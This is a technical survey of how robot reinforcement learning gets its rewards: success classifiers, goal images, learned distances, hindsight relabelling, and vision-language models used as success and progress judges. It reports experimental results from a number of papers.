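All these policies succeeded in all 100 of their test trials. A person judged each attempt at another task, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower without toppling it.

The reward clearly contributed something that the demonstrations did not. Luo and colleagues trained comparison policies to imitate people, using the same number of training episodes and a similar amount of human correction but no reward. These policies inserted the memory module in 29% of trials and fitted the timing belt in 2%. The computer also booted after the robot carried out the four motherboard assembly steps in sequence, a check that didn't depend on a camera.

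The classifier accuracies are harder to interpret, because most training pictures show failures. If the test pictures had the same mix, five failures to every success, a classifier that always answered "failure" would be 83% accurate. A classifier with 95% accuracy might make all its mistakes on failures, accepting 6% of them, or all on successes, rejecting 30% of them. These two kinds of mistake would affect training very differently, and the accuracy figure alone doesn't distinguish them.

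A classifier with 95% accuracy can train a policy that always succeeds, possibly because many of the errors fall in the fraction of a second when a part is sliding into place. An error there only makes the reward arrive slightly early or late. Human corrections also keep the robot close to the kinds of attempts the operator recorded. The reported figures can't show how much each factor contributes.

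*PAKT* applied the recipe to a 3D-printed peg, a memory module, and two parts of a data-centre computer tray: a fixture used in testing and a busbar, which carries power across the tray. The team trained a separate classifier for each task because success looks too different from task to task. Each classifier used only wrist cameras and stayed fixed throughout training. The final policies succeeded in 98% to 100% of trials, taking about four seconds for the memory module and about two for each of the other tasks. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the classifiers, and the team trained the policy more than once only for the memory module.

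The same experiments suggest that the software controlling the arm's motion, rather than the reward, limited the robot's performance. When *PAKT* ran HIL-SERL's original method on the memory module, the policy succeeded in an average of 88% of trials over five training runs, compared with the 100% that Luo and colleagues had reported. Replacing the control software while keeping the same reward design raised this to 99%. For the busbar, the same change raised the success rate from 85% to 98%.

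### One detector for 12 tasks

In 2021, Kalashnikov and colleagues tried to spread the work of building success detectors over many tasks by training a single network. The network took the last image of an episode and a code for the task, such as lifting a carrot or placing an object on a plate. It output a probability of success, which the system converted to a reward of 0 or 1. People without technical training could define a new task by showing examples of the finished state, along with near misses such as an object beside the plate.

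A shared network still needed labels for each task, many more than HIL-SERL later used. The robots worked in cluttered bins, and the detector made mistakes when the lighting or background changed or when a robot reached an unfamiliar state. The team kept labelling the pictures it got wrong and retraining the network until they had about 5,000 labels per task, or about 60,000 for 12 tasks.

The team could also use the detector on old recordings, which a switch would have covered only if it had been installed at the time. When a robot had lifted whatever object it could, the detector could label whether that object was, for example, a toy sausage. The robots had made 5,400 attempts to lift the sausage, of which 800 succeeded, and the general lifting data contained another 11,200 successful sausage lifts. A policy trained on all 12,000 successes and the failures from the sausage attempts succeeded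 only 3% of the time. The policy trained on all 12 tasks, which also learned from failures in the other tasks, reached 39%. Many of those failures were successful grasps of the wrong object, which are near misses for this task.

Later work has mostly reduced the number of labels needed to train each task's classifier. HIL-SERL's classifiers need about a quarter as many labels per task as MT-Opt's, largely because each one only has to work in a single fixed scene.

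### When the workcell changes

The recipe's dependence on a fixed scene is also its main weakness. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they varied conditions only a little and did not test HIL-SERL in unstructured surroundings. The policy did cope when someone moved the motherboard or knocked a part from the gripper, but this tested the policy more than the classifier. MT-Opt provides better evidence of what happens over a long period, and its detector needed repeated retraining.

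Some changes are easy to anticipate. *PAKT* fixes the camera's exposure, which stops the picture from changing brightness when the gripper fills the view but makes it darker in a darker room. The peg and board in its first task are both white, so a classifier trained on them may fail with a black peg. Side cameras are also sensitive to small rotations if the crop is a fixed window. At a distance of 60 cm, turning the camera by one degree shifts its view by about a centimetre, a quarter of the width of a 4 cm crop. A wrist camera at least stays in the same place relative to the gripper.

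An engineer can guard against these changes by recording successes and near misses under different lights, with different copies of the part, and with the cameras moved slightly. But each variation adds to the five minutes, and the engineer has to think of it in advance. A detector for a factory cell with covered windows and one type of part needs far fewer variations than one for a kitchen.

Training new success classifiers for each task takes modest effort in a laboratory. HIL-SERL needed four classifiers for its motherboard and three for its shelf. At five minutes each, that is 35 minutes of recording, compared with 11 hours of training for the seven policies. Luo and colleagues list the need to train every policy from scratch as something to improve. Choosing the cameras and crops and deciding which near misses to record also takes time and some skill.

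Recording time adds up for a robot that has to do many jobs in many places. A household robot with 500 chores would need more than 40 hours of recording in every home, even if five minutes were enough for each chore. Somebody would also have to record new images whenever the family bought different plates or moved a lamp.

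## Giving the robot a picture of the goal

Preparing a household robot for 500 chores would take much less work if each chore needed one photograph instead of 1,200 labelled pictures. To make the goal image for towel folding, for example, someone folds the towel, photographs it and shakes it out again.

With a goal image, nobody has to label anything or put the task into words, which helps when the goal is something like the shape of a rope on a table. An image also has the same number of pixels however many objects it shows. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals*, Nair, Pong and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated arm to push two pucks to the places shown in a goal image. The same policy did just as well with only one puck or none on the table.

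Goal images also let one policy do many tasks. A goal-conditioned policy takes in the current view and a goal image, then picks an action that should bring the view closer to the goal. An operator can give the trained policy a new goal image without retraining it.

The hard part is measuring how far the current picture *o* is from the goal picture *g*. The reward is usually the negative of that distance, or how much the distance shrinks at each step, so a poor measure of distance gives a poor reward.

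### Why comparing pixels fails

The obvious measure subtracts one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, and averages the squared differences:

$$d(o, g) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (o_i - g_i)^2$$

Suppose the picture has 10,000 pixels, of which the puck covers 50 and the arm 1,500. If the puck is in the wrong place, 100 pixels differ from the goal picture, 50 where the puck is and 50 where it should be. If the arm is entirely out of place, 3,000 pixels differ. The robot gains about 30 times as much from copying the arm's pose in the picture as from moving the puck.

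The measure also doesn't reward moving the puck closer to its target until the two overlap. Before then, 100 pixels differ from the goal image whether the puck is 5 cm or 30 cm away. A cloud passing the window changes all 10,000 pixels, even if the puck hasn't moved.

### Comparing compressed pictures

Nair and colleagues compress both pictures before comparing them. Their method, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG), starts by recording pictures while the arm moves about at random. A network called a variational autoencoder then learns to squeeze each picture into a short list of numbers, its latent code, and to rebuild the picture from the code. With so few numbers available, the code has to record what varies between pictures, such as the positions of the arm and the puck. If *e* is the part of the network that produces the code, the reward is

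$$r = -\lVert e(o) - e(g) \rVert$$

Training also keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution, so a code drawn at random usually represents a plausible scene. The robot practises reaching these "imagined" goals, so nobody has to supply goal images until training is over. As the policy improves and reaches new states, the team keeps training the autoencoder on the new pictures.

On a physical Sawyer arm, RIG learned to reach positions shown in a picture after about an hour of practice. Pushing a puck took 25,000 steps, which would be about two and a half hours at the same rate. Over 15 test attempts, the puck finished an average of 4.5 cm from its goal, compared with 14.9 cm for a method based on pixel distance. Nair and colleagues measured these distances by hand. They did not set a threshold for success, so their results can't be compared with the classifiers' success rates. The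 two methods also gave the policy different inputs, but in a simulated test that changed only the reward, the policy still learned faster with latent distance than with pixel distance.

Compression reduces the problem of small objects without removing it. The autoencoder is still trained to minimize the pixel error in the rebuilt picture, and leaving out a small screw adds very little to that error. If the code omits the screw, the reward cannot depend on where the screw is. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) adds that a latent distance learned in advance may be wrong for some pictures, and a policy can exploit those errors.

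### Counting the steps between two states

Two pictures can look alike even when the robot needs many steps to get from one to the other. A peg in the neighbouring hole looks nearly right, but the robot has to pull it out, move it and insert it again. When the peg is hovering over the correct hole, the robot may be only ten steps from finishing.

Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, therefore define distance as the number of steps the policy takes, on average, to get from one state to the other:

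$$d^{\pi}(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\,[\,j - i \mid s_i = s,\ s_j = s',\ j \ge i\,]$$

A network learns to predict *j* − *i*, the time between two moments *i* and *j* in the same recorded episode. The recording already contains the right answer, so training needs no labels.

The average covers only the trips that reached the goal, which makes risky routes look good. Suppose one route takes two steps but usually knocks the peg off the table, while another takes three and always works. Every successful trip by the first route took two steps, so the network learns a distance of 2 however rarely the route works. A policy that minimised the predicted distance would always choose that route. Hartikainen and colleagues instead add up the distances at every step and train the policy to minimise the total. Losing the peg then raises the total sharply, because the distance stays large for the rest of the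 episode. In a simulated valve-turning task, the policy learned with the total and failed without it. That simulation was deterministic, though, and the team says it doesn't fully understand why the total helped there.

In eight hours, Hartikainen and colleagues trained a physical robot hand with nine joints to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using images of only 32 by 32 pixels. Ten times during the first four hours, a person looked at how recent episodes had ended and picked the ending closest to the desired result as the goal. This takes less work than arranging a scene and photographing it. It also keeps the goal among states the robot has visited, where the learned distances are most reliable. The hand ended about as close to the target angle as it did with a hand-tuned reward based on the true angle, or with the classifier method VICE, which needed 20 pictures of the finished state. The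 paper reports the remaining angle, not a success rate.

This distance is specific to one robot, one scene and one policy. As the policy changes, the number of steps it needs changes too, so the network has to keep learning from new attempts.

### Learning distance from videos of people

In *VIP*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) looked for a distance that would work on tasks it had never been trained on. They trained an image encoder on part of Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of everyday activities, without robot images or labels. When someone in a video closes a drawer, each frame should be a little closer to the final frame than the previous frame was.

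Ma and colleagues treat the last frame of a clip as the goal and give every earlier frame a reward of −1, so a frame's value is minus the discounted number of frames left. Learning such a value normally requires knowing which action came between two frames, which the videos do not record. They avoid this requirement by rewriting the problem as its dual, an equivalent form that does not include the actions.

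Let φ be the encoder and write *D*(*o*) for the distance ‖φ(*o*) − φ(*g*)‖ between a frame and the goal frame. Training minimises

$$L(\phi) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\,[D(o_0)] + \log \mathbb{E}\,\big[\exp\big(1 + \gamma D(o') - D(o)\big)\big]$$

Here *o*<sub>0</sub> is the first frame of the clip, and *o* and *o*′ are two consecutive frames. The 1 becomes 0 when *o* is the goal itself. (The paper prints the two distances in the exponent with opposite signs, but its own derivation leads to this form.)

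The first term pulls the start of the clip towards the goal. The second penalises any step on which the distance fails to fall. With γ at 0.98, a frame at distance 5 followed by one at distance 4 contributes exp(−0.08), or 0.92, to the average inside the logarithm. If the next frame is at distance 6 instead, the contribution is exp(1.88), or 6.6. In the resulting embedding, distance shrinks fairly smoothly as a task advances. The robot's reward at each step is the drop in distance, *D*(*o*<sub>t</sub>) − *D*(*o*<sub>t+1</sub>).

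On a physical Franka arm, the team recorded about 20 demonstrations of each of four tasks and trained a policy only on those recordings. The reward set the weight of each recorded action, so the policy copied actions more strongly when they brought the scene closer to the goal image. The table gives success rates over ten trials. The middle column shows plain imitation with the same encoder, and the last shows the same method using R3M, an earlier encoder trained on the same video collection.

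| Task | VIP reward | Imitation, no reward | R3M reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Pushing a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Placing a toy melon | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Folding a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% |

Ten trials are too few to distinguish a 100% success rate from 80%, but the gaps on the melon and the towel are too large to be chance. An encoder trained with the same objective on only the 20 demonstrations scored 0% on every task, so the variety of the human videos evidently mattered.

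These tests were less demanding of the reward than trial-and-error learning would have been. The robot learned from recordings of a person doing the task properly, so its policy had little opportunity to find pictures that the encoder misjudged. In a simulated kitchen, where a program searched for the movements with the highest reward, VIP solved at most 44% of tasks. It solved more as the search became more thorough, while the other encoders often solved fewer.

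### Storing a failure as a success

Early in training, a robot misses nearly every goal it attempts, but hindsight relabelling lets it learn from those misses. Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. *ARCHER* (2018) describes it as returning failed episodes to the training data as successes at a different goal. The replacement goal is a state that the robot reached later in the same episode, according to *Preliminary Tests of the Anticipatory Classifier System with Hindsight Experience Replay* (2026).

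Suppose a puck can sit at three places on a table, A, B and C, and each attempt is a single push. The reward is 1 if the puck ends up where the goal image shows it and 0 otherwise. In the first attempt, the puck starts at A and the goal is C, but the push only moves it to B. In the second, the puck starts at B and the goal is A, but the robot pushes it the wrong way, to C. The robot has failed twice, and the algorithm stores each attempt twice:

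| Attempt | What happened | Goal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, original | Puck moved from A to B | C | 0 |
| 1, relabelled | Puck moved from A to B | B | 1 |
| 2, original | Puck moved from B to C | A | 0 |
| 2, relabelled | Puck moved from B to C | C | 1 |

The algorithm learns from the last row that pushing from B has a value of 1 when the goal is C. The first row records a push that brought the puck to B while the goal was C. With a discount of 0.96, the value of that push is now 0 + 0.96 × 1, or 0.96. The robot has learned a two-push route from A to C without ever completing it.

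Relabelling is valid because the puck moves the same way whatever the robot was trying to achieve. It requires a goal-conditioned policy and an algorithm that can learn from data collected while pursuing another goal. A relabelled success is certain to be correct because a picture always matches itself, so Lin and colleagues could train with a reward given only for an exact match. RIG takes half its replacement goals from the same episode and half from its imagined scenes, a mixture that worked better than either source alone in simulation.

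But relabelling does not make up for a poor measure of distance. The pixel-based method that left the puck 14.9 cm from its goal on the Sawyer arm also used relabelling. In Hartikainen and colleagues' simulated valve task, relabelling was enough when the goal was described by three numbers but failed when it was a picture made of 3,072 numbers. Relabelling also cannot teach the robot about things that have never happened. If the arm never touches the puck, every replacement goal shows the puck at its starting point.

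### A goal image beside an instruction

By late 2025, a goal image could be one input among several. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to estimate progress, using about 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human video. The model receives a written instruction, images of the start and the goal, and images from several cameras before and after a movement. It outputs a gain as a share of the work remaining, and a loss as a share of the progress already made. Going from 60% to 80% complete therefore counts as +50%, and falling from 60% to 30% counts as −50%.

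The system makes three estimates of progress and averages them. The first is a running total of the changes from moment to moment, the second compares the current view with the start, and the third compares it with the goal image. The third is the most sensitive near the end of a task, while the first picks up small movements but accumulates errors. In an experiment on three physical tasks, policies trained with the average succeeded 85.0% of the time. When only one estimate was used, success fell to 70.0% with the running total, 65.7% with the comparison to the start and 62.5% with the comparison to the goal. The model received the goal image in every case, so these figures do not measure the image's separate contribution.

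Adding each gain in progress directly to the reward has a drawback, because a robot that quickly gets to 90% and stops there earns almost as much as one that finishes. Tan and colleagues use this reward instead:

$$r = r_{\text{done}} + \gamma \Phi(o') - \Phi(o)$$

Φ is the progress estimate, and *r*<sub>done</sub> is 1 once Φ reaches 95% and 0 before that. Over a long episode, the discounted sum of the other two terms comes to minus the progress at the start, whatever the robot does, so they guide the robot without changing which policy is best. When the team used the plain gain in progress instead, success on the three tasks fell from 85.0% to 41.3%, because the robot learned to stop at a state that was nearly good enough.

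Across eight physical tasks, including capping a pen, folding a towel and fitting a block over four pegs, the full system averaged 95.2% success after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. A comparison method that rewarded only completion averaged 68.0%. People stepped in to correct the robot during training, and the model first adapted to each task from one human demonstration. Without that adaptation, success on three tasks dropped to 63.2%, so the model did not work well from a new goal image alone, despite having been trained on thousands of hours of video.

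*Robometer* treats the goal image and the demonstration as burdens, and its own reward model needs only the video and a written instruction. For Robo-Dopamine, providing the goal image probably takes little extra work, since the last frame of the demonstration shows the completed task and can serve as that image.

### What a photograph fixes and what it leaves out

A goal image specifies everything in view, including details that don't matter to the task. If the photograph shows a mug with its handle to the left, a mug in the right place with its handle to the right counts as unfinished. The same applies to the arm's final pose, the creases in a towel and a stray cup at the back of the table. The labelled examples for a success classifier can vary in all these ways, so the classifier can learn to ignore them, but a single picture cannot show which details matter. Early work on hindsight replay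 avoided the problem by choosing a few relevant numbers by hand, such as an object's position, but this brings back the need to measure them.

A better encoder can reduce the effect. In one Robo-Dopamine example, someone moved the target while the policy was fitting its block. The progress estimate dropped when the block missed and rose again as the robot recovered, despite the target's new position. A pixel comparison probably would not have tracked the recovery correctly, though a single example does not establish an error rate.

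A more basic limitation is that some tasks have no distinctive final picture. Stirred soup can look the same as unstirred soup, so the robot would start with nearly the full reward, and moving could only lower it. A picture also cannot specify that a robot should pour without spilling on the way, keep a pole balanced or tighten a screw that already looks tight. Hartikainen and colleagues acknowledge that walking does not fit their method directly. In simulation, they got round this by always choosing the farthest-forward state as the goal, which works for covering distance but not for walking at a steady pace.

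The photograph also has to come from the robot's own scene, or one very like it. According to *What Can I Do Here?* (2021), RIG learns within a single environment. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) adds that RIG assumes the robot can reach any imagined goal at any time. If the puck was red in some episodes and blue in others, RIG may set a blue puck as the goal when only the red one is on the table. VIP's encoder learned from footage of other people's kitchens, but each of its robot tasks still needed a goal image.

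If the household robot's owner bought new plates, they would need to retake only one photograph for each affected chore. But someone has to finish the chore by hand before taking the photograph, whereas the owner could type "put the plates in the rack" before the plates arrived.

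## Asking an off-the-shelf vision-language model

A robot that gets its reward from a general vision-language model needs only a written instruction for each task, and one person could type the instructions for all 500 household chores in an afternoon. The model has already learned what plates and racks look like from internet pictures and text, so nobody has to photograph the finished job, label examples or train a network. An engineer can also use the model to score old recordings against a new instruction. When the developer releases a better version, the rewards for every chore should improve at once.

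The engineer still has to turn the model's output into a number, and how they do this can matter as much as which model they choose.

### Comparing a picture with a sentence

The first general models that researchers used as judges did not answer questions. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a pair of networks. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a sentence into a list of the same length. OpenAI trained them on captioned pictures, so that a picture and its own caption get similar lists. In 2023, Rocamonde and colleagues used this similarity as a reward:

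$$r = \frac{e_I(o)\cdot e_T(x)}{\lVert e_I(o)\rVert\,\lVert e_T(x)\rVert}$$

Here *e<sub>I</sub>* and *e<sub>T</sub>* are the two networks, *o* is the robot's current picture and *x* is the sentence. A picture of a peg lying beside a hole contains nearly everything the sentence "a peg in a hole" mentions, so it probably scores almost as high as a picture of the completed task.

RoboCLIP, which Sontakke and colleagues introduced the same year, compares whole videos. It encodes 32 frames of an attempt as one vector and takes the dot product with the vector for a demonstration. The robot receives the result as its reward when the episode ends. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) found that RoboCLIP's raw scores for successful videos of the same task differed by up to a factor of a thousand. Even after the scores were rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, policies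 trained on them failed at all four simulated tasks tested.

### Asking yes or no

A model that produces text can judge directly whether an attempt succeeded. Gumbsch and colleagues send the model five evenly spaced frames from the attempt, along with the task instruction. They prompt it to output 1 if the robot has completed the task and 0 if not, and use that answer as the reward for the whole episode.

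Their judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. On two simulated tasks, they also tried showing it every frame or only the last one, asking it to explain its answer, and adding a demonstration for comparison. Each change led to worse policies, possibly because a longer prompt makes the question harder for the model. Using a 32-billion-parameter version did not substantially improve the results.

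### Asking for progress in shuffled order

Generative Value Learning (GVL), which Ma, the lead author of VIP, and other colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model estimate what percentage of the task is complete in each frame. If the frames came in order, the model could answer 0, 10, 20 and so on without using the pictures, because most recordings of a task move towards its end. GVL therefore gives the model the first frame, marked as 0%, followed by the others in random order. Software then puts the answers back in sequence, and they rise steadily only if the model could tell from each picture how far the task had progressed.

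The usual measure of this is value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between the scores and the true order of the frames. It is 1 if the scores rise throughout, about 0 if they are random, and −1 if they fall throughout. If a model gives four successive frames 0%, 60%, 30% and 100%, only the middle two are out of order, so the VOC is 0.8.

GVL works much better with large proprietary models than with open ones. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) tested it on recordings from 33 robot datasets and measured a VOC of 0.572 with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.218 for Qwen3-VL-8B and −0.019 for Molmo2-8B, both open models.

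### Reading the probability of "True"

Chen and colleagues suspected that the open models could recognise progress but were bad at writing it down as a number. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token it could produce next. A written yes or no discards most of this information, since probabilities of 0.01 and 0.45 for "yes" can both come out as "no". TOPReward, which the team released in February 2026, reads the probability itself:

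1. The software takes the video from the start of the attempt up to step *t*, with the frames in order.
2. It adds a statement that the video shows a robot completing the instructed task, and asks whether the statement is true.
3. It stops before the model writes an answer and reads the probability that the next token is "True".

The reward is the logarithm of that probability:

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid o_{1:t}, x)$$

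The team chose "True" because its probability differed more between successful and failed attempts than any other token's. The probability of the whole instruction worked less well. The team thinks this is because an apple in view makes the word "apple" likely whether or not the robot has peeled it.

Repeating the three steps for several values of *t* gives a curve, which the team rescales to run from 0 to 1:

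$$s_t = \frac{r_t - \min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j}$$

If the probability of "True" goes from 0.01 to 0.05 to 0.2, the rewards are −4.6, −3.0 and −1.6, and the progress scores are 0, 0.54 and 1. The rescaling requires the complete episode, so a robot cannot use these scores as a live reward. The rescaling also gives the best moment of a failed attempt a score of 1, however low the model's probability of success was.

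To test the method, Chen and colleagues built ManiRewardBench, a set of recordings covering 130 tasks on four kinds of robot, including folding a towel, building a pyramid and rotating a marker by 45 degrees. People marked when each stage of a task began and ended. The table gives the VOC for 497 successful attempts from this set and for the 33 older datasets.

| Model | GVL, ManiRewardBench | TOPReward, ManiRewardBench | GVL, older datasets | TOPReward, older datasets |
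|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.316 | 0.942 | 0.218 | 0.874 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | – | 0.864 | – | 0.890 |
| Molmo2-8B | −0.003 | 0.619 | −0.019 | 0.525 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 0.572 | 0.430 |

With Qwen3-VL-8B, TOPReward's progress scores on ManiRewardBench differed from the human annotations by an average of 13 percentage points.

TOPReward also keeps the frames in order, so its comparison with GVL changes two things at once. With ordered frames, a clip might score higher just for being longer. Chen and colleagues checked this by pairing 150 successful videos with instructions from other tasks, and the average reward fell from −1.68 to −5.04, so the score does depend on the instruction. But telling one task from another is easier than telling a finished task from a nearly finished one. An average of −1.68 also corresponds to a probability of only about 19%, so a success threshold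 of 50% would reject many good attempts.

For success detection, the team combined TOPReward's rise over an attempt with a yes-or-no question about the whole video. On 150 successes and 129 failures, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 97% with the larger one. The combined score depends on the average and spread of all 279 attempts, which a robot would not have when it starts training, and someone would still have to pick a threshold for success.

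On a physical arm, the team used TOPReward to weight human demonstrations, so that the policy copied a step more strongly if the score rose during it. With 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks, the policy earned 40.7 points out of 60, including partial credit, while plain imitation earned 28.7. This was a less demanding test of the reward than trial-and-error learning would be, as were VIP's tests on a physical arm.

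### A disputed ranking

The Robometer paper, which introduces a model trained specifically to score robot videos, ranks TOPReward low in its own comparison. That result need not contradict Chen and colleagues, whose figures show that the order depends on which vision-language model TOPReward uses. On ManiRewardBench, they measured a VOC of 0.858 for Robometer. TOPReward scored well above that with Qwen3-VL-8B, about the same with Qwen3-VL-32B and far below it with Molmo2-8B.

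The format of the prompt matters as much. Most models are meant to be prompted with a chat template, which marks the user's words and the model's reply as turns in a conversation. When Chen and colleagues added a chat template on three parts of ManiRewardBench, Qwen3-VL-8B's average VOC fell from 0.945 to 0.500. Google's interface to Gemini always applies a template, which may partly explain TOPReward's weak result with Gemini.

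The choice of metric could also reverse the ranking. VOC on successful attempts measures only whether scores rise over time, so a score that just tracked elapsed time would get a perfect 1. A test that includes failures measures whether the score stays low when the robot drops the peg. A low rank for TOPReward would conflict with the 0.942 only if both came from the same base model, prompt format and metric.

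### Letting a second model rewrite the question

Gumbsch and colleagues tried to improve the judge by changing only its instruction. To show how it can fail, they first trained a policy in simulation to put a nut on a peg, using Qwen3-VL-8B's verdict at every step as the reward. The reward rose over training, but the policy never put the nut on the peg. On recorded demonstrations of this task, the judge accepted 5.3% of the clips that ended before the nut was in place and only 0.6% of those that ended after. At those rates, an average unfinished step receives about nine times as much reward as a finished one.

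Their method, Demo2Reward, searches for a better instruction before training starts:

1. A person records between 3 and 10 successful demonstrations and labels each frame as finished or unfinished.
2. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at every possible frame, so a 100-frame recording yields 100 clips.
3. The judge scores all the clips using the current instruction.
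4. A second vision-language model sees a labelled demonstration, the judge's error rates and five clips that it got wrong, and writes a new instruction.
5. The software keeps the new instruction if it scores better, and repeats the process 100 times.

The score for an instruction *p* is

$$\hat{O}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01\,\text{TPR}(p)$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. The small weight on TPR makes avoiding false positives the priority. But an instruction that leads the judge to reject everything already scores 1.00, and a perfect one scores only 1.01. Once a search finds an instruction that rejects everything, it rarely gets away from it, so the team runs ten searches and keeps the best result. Gumbsch and colleagues put the time for one search at between an hour and a half and four hours.

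| Simulated task | Unfinished clips accepted, before and after | Finished clips accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a can in its container | 26.1%, 0% | 100%, 68.8% |
| Putting a nut on a peg | 5.3%, 0% | 0.6%, 14.9% |
| Pulling a box with a stick | 0%, 0% | 0%, 41.3% |
| Fitting a square nut on a square peg | 1.4%, 0% | 33.3%, 6.7% |

As with ENPIRE's checks, these rates come from the recordings that guided the search, so they are probably optimistic. Every clip also comes from a successful attempt, so the unfinished clips show a can on its way to the right container, never one that the robot has dropped or put in the wrong place.

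Policies trained with the new instructions nevertheless performed better. In four simulated Metaworld tasks, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40% compared with the original wording, but usually not to the level reached with a ground-truth reward. On a physical arm putting a lid on a pot, the policy's success rate after about 100 episodes was 20% higher than with the original wording and similar to that of a policy trained on a position check. That check counted success when the gripper was within about 3 cm of a target, so it could not detect whether the lid had slipped. The team repeated the training three times but tried only this physical task.

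Some of the instructions that worked describe the scene wrongly. One calls a blue stick red, and another, for closing a box with its cover, requires the box to be lifted clear of the table. Gumbsch and colleagues suggest that such wording fits how the model perceives the images. If so, the instructions are partly fitted to one model and one camera, and there is little reason to expect them to work after an upgrade to the model. The engineer would then have to search for new instructions for every task, which would offset some of the benefit of a better model.

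### Google's models for robots

Google sells access to general models with extra training for robotics, and it advertises success detection as one of their main uses. *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, April 2026) claims that the new model detects success better than its predecessor, ER 1.5, or Gemini 3.0 Flash, the general model on which it builds. Graesser and Xu emphasise its ability to combine views from several cameras, for example to decide whether a robot has put a blue pen in a black holder. Google's tests with one camera and with several used different examples, so they can't show how much the extra views help.

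ER 2 followed in July. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's documentation, it builds on Gemini 3.5 Flash, with additional training data for robotics. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that it detects success from raw video and can catch spills and slips during an attempt. They also give two sets of figures, which are Google's own:

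- In a test that divided progress into five bands of 20 percentage points, ER 2 chose the right band for 57.4% of frames. Random guessing would get 20%.
- When asked to find the frame in which an event happened, such as the moment to stop pouring coffee, it was 91.3% accurate, with an average error of 0.96 seconds.

Google says ER 2 beat competing models on the first test, but it still put more than 40% of frames in the wrong band, which would make a dense reward noisy. An error of 0.96 seconds is nearly ten steps for a policy that acts ten times a second, and about twice the delay of a person pressing a button. An error that size hardly matters if the plates stay in the rack, but it could make a cup overflow.

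### Delay, viewpoint and small gaps

A small success classifier can check every step, but a model with billions of parameters is far slower, and Gumbsch and colleagues consider it infeasible to query one that often on a real robot. TOPReward also needs more computation per query as an attempt goes on, because each query covers the video so far. Scoring all 100 steps of a ten-second episode this way would require processing 5,050 frames, compared with 100 for a single query at the end. Hansen and Xu claim a delay of less than a second for ER 2, which is fast enough to check whether a chore is done, but the answer would still arrive several steps late.

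Most of these experiments therefore query the model only once per episode. This limits the number of model calls, but the model can't stop an attempt when the task is complete. In the lid experiment, every episode ran for 30 steps, even if the robot completed the task earlier.

The judge also needs a suitable view. Gumbsch and colleagues always gave it images from a camera that showed the whole scene, even when the policy used a gripper camera. They warn that an optimised instruction may stop working if the visual conditions change. Their images were 224 pixels wide, so if one covers half a metre of table, each pixel spans about 2.2 mm. That is too coarse to show small gaps unless the software crops the image, as it does for the assembly classifiers.

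Sharper images would solve only part of the problem. Chen and colleagues expect noisy scores on tasks that depend on precise alignment or small objects when the model can't visually distinguish one stage from the next. ER 1.6 can zoom in on part of an image and run code to measure it, which raised its accuracy at reading gauges from 86% to 93%. However, Google tested success detection with this feature switched off. Graesser and Xu invite users to submit 10 to 50 labelled images of the model's mistakes if it handles their specialised tasks badly, to help Google improve later versions.

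## Training vision-language models to be robot reward models

Several research groups train open vision-language models on robot videos labeled with scores, rather than sending examples of a general model's misjudgments to its developer and waiting for the next version. The resulting reward model still takes a written instruction, so one model could in principle be used for every robot and every task.

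In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues trained Flamingo, an early vision-language model, on human judgements of success, each framed as a question about a video. In a simulated household and on a real robot arm, the model handled new wording and altered scenes better than purpose-built detectors did. It had more difficulty with unfamiliar first-person videos of people.

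The argument for further training is that general models make mistakes. Lee and colleagues collected some from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a 2025 predecessor of Google's current robotics models. It gave one attempt to open a drawer 5 out of 5 although the drawer stayed shut, and another 2 out of 5 although the drawer opened. When the team asked for a description of the failed attempt, the model named the objects correctly, including a can of green beans, but then described fingers closing around the handle and pulling. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model had partial evidence and filled in the rest with what usually happens in such a task.

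### Making failures out of successes

Robot datasets contain few failures. Open X-Embodiment, a collection that most of these projects draw on, pools about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. Laboratories recorded them mainly to train policies by imitation, and nearly all of them succeed. A reward model trained only on these videos could minimise its error by predicting success every time.

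Some real failures are available. In RoboArena, a shared testing project, people run competing policies and score each attempt from 0 to 100. But all its attempts use one type of arm. To cover other robots, teams have found several ways to get failures from the successes they already have:

- **Changing the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a partial success if the instruction is to put the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure if it is to clean the pot. This reverses hindsight relabelling, which turns failures into successes.
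- **Cutting the video short.** If the recording stops while the pepper is in the air, the robot has not finished.
- **Playing part of the video backwards**, so that the pepper comes out of the pot again.
- **Disturbing a simulated demonstration** with random movements, so that the arm misses or drops the object.

Comparing attempts helps with real failures that nobody has scored. A robot that lifted a pepper and then dropped it clearly did worse than one that finished the task, even though it is hard to say whether the first robot got 40% or 60% of the way.

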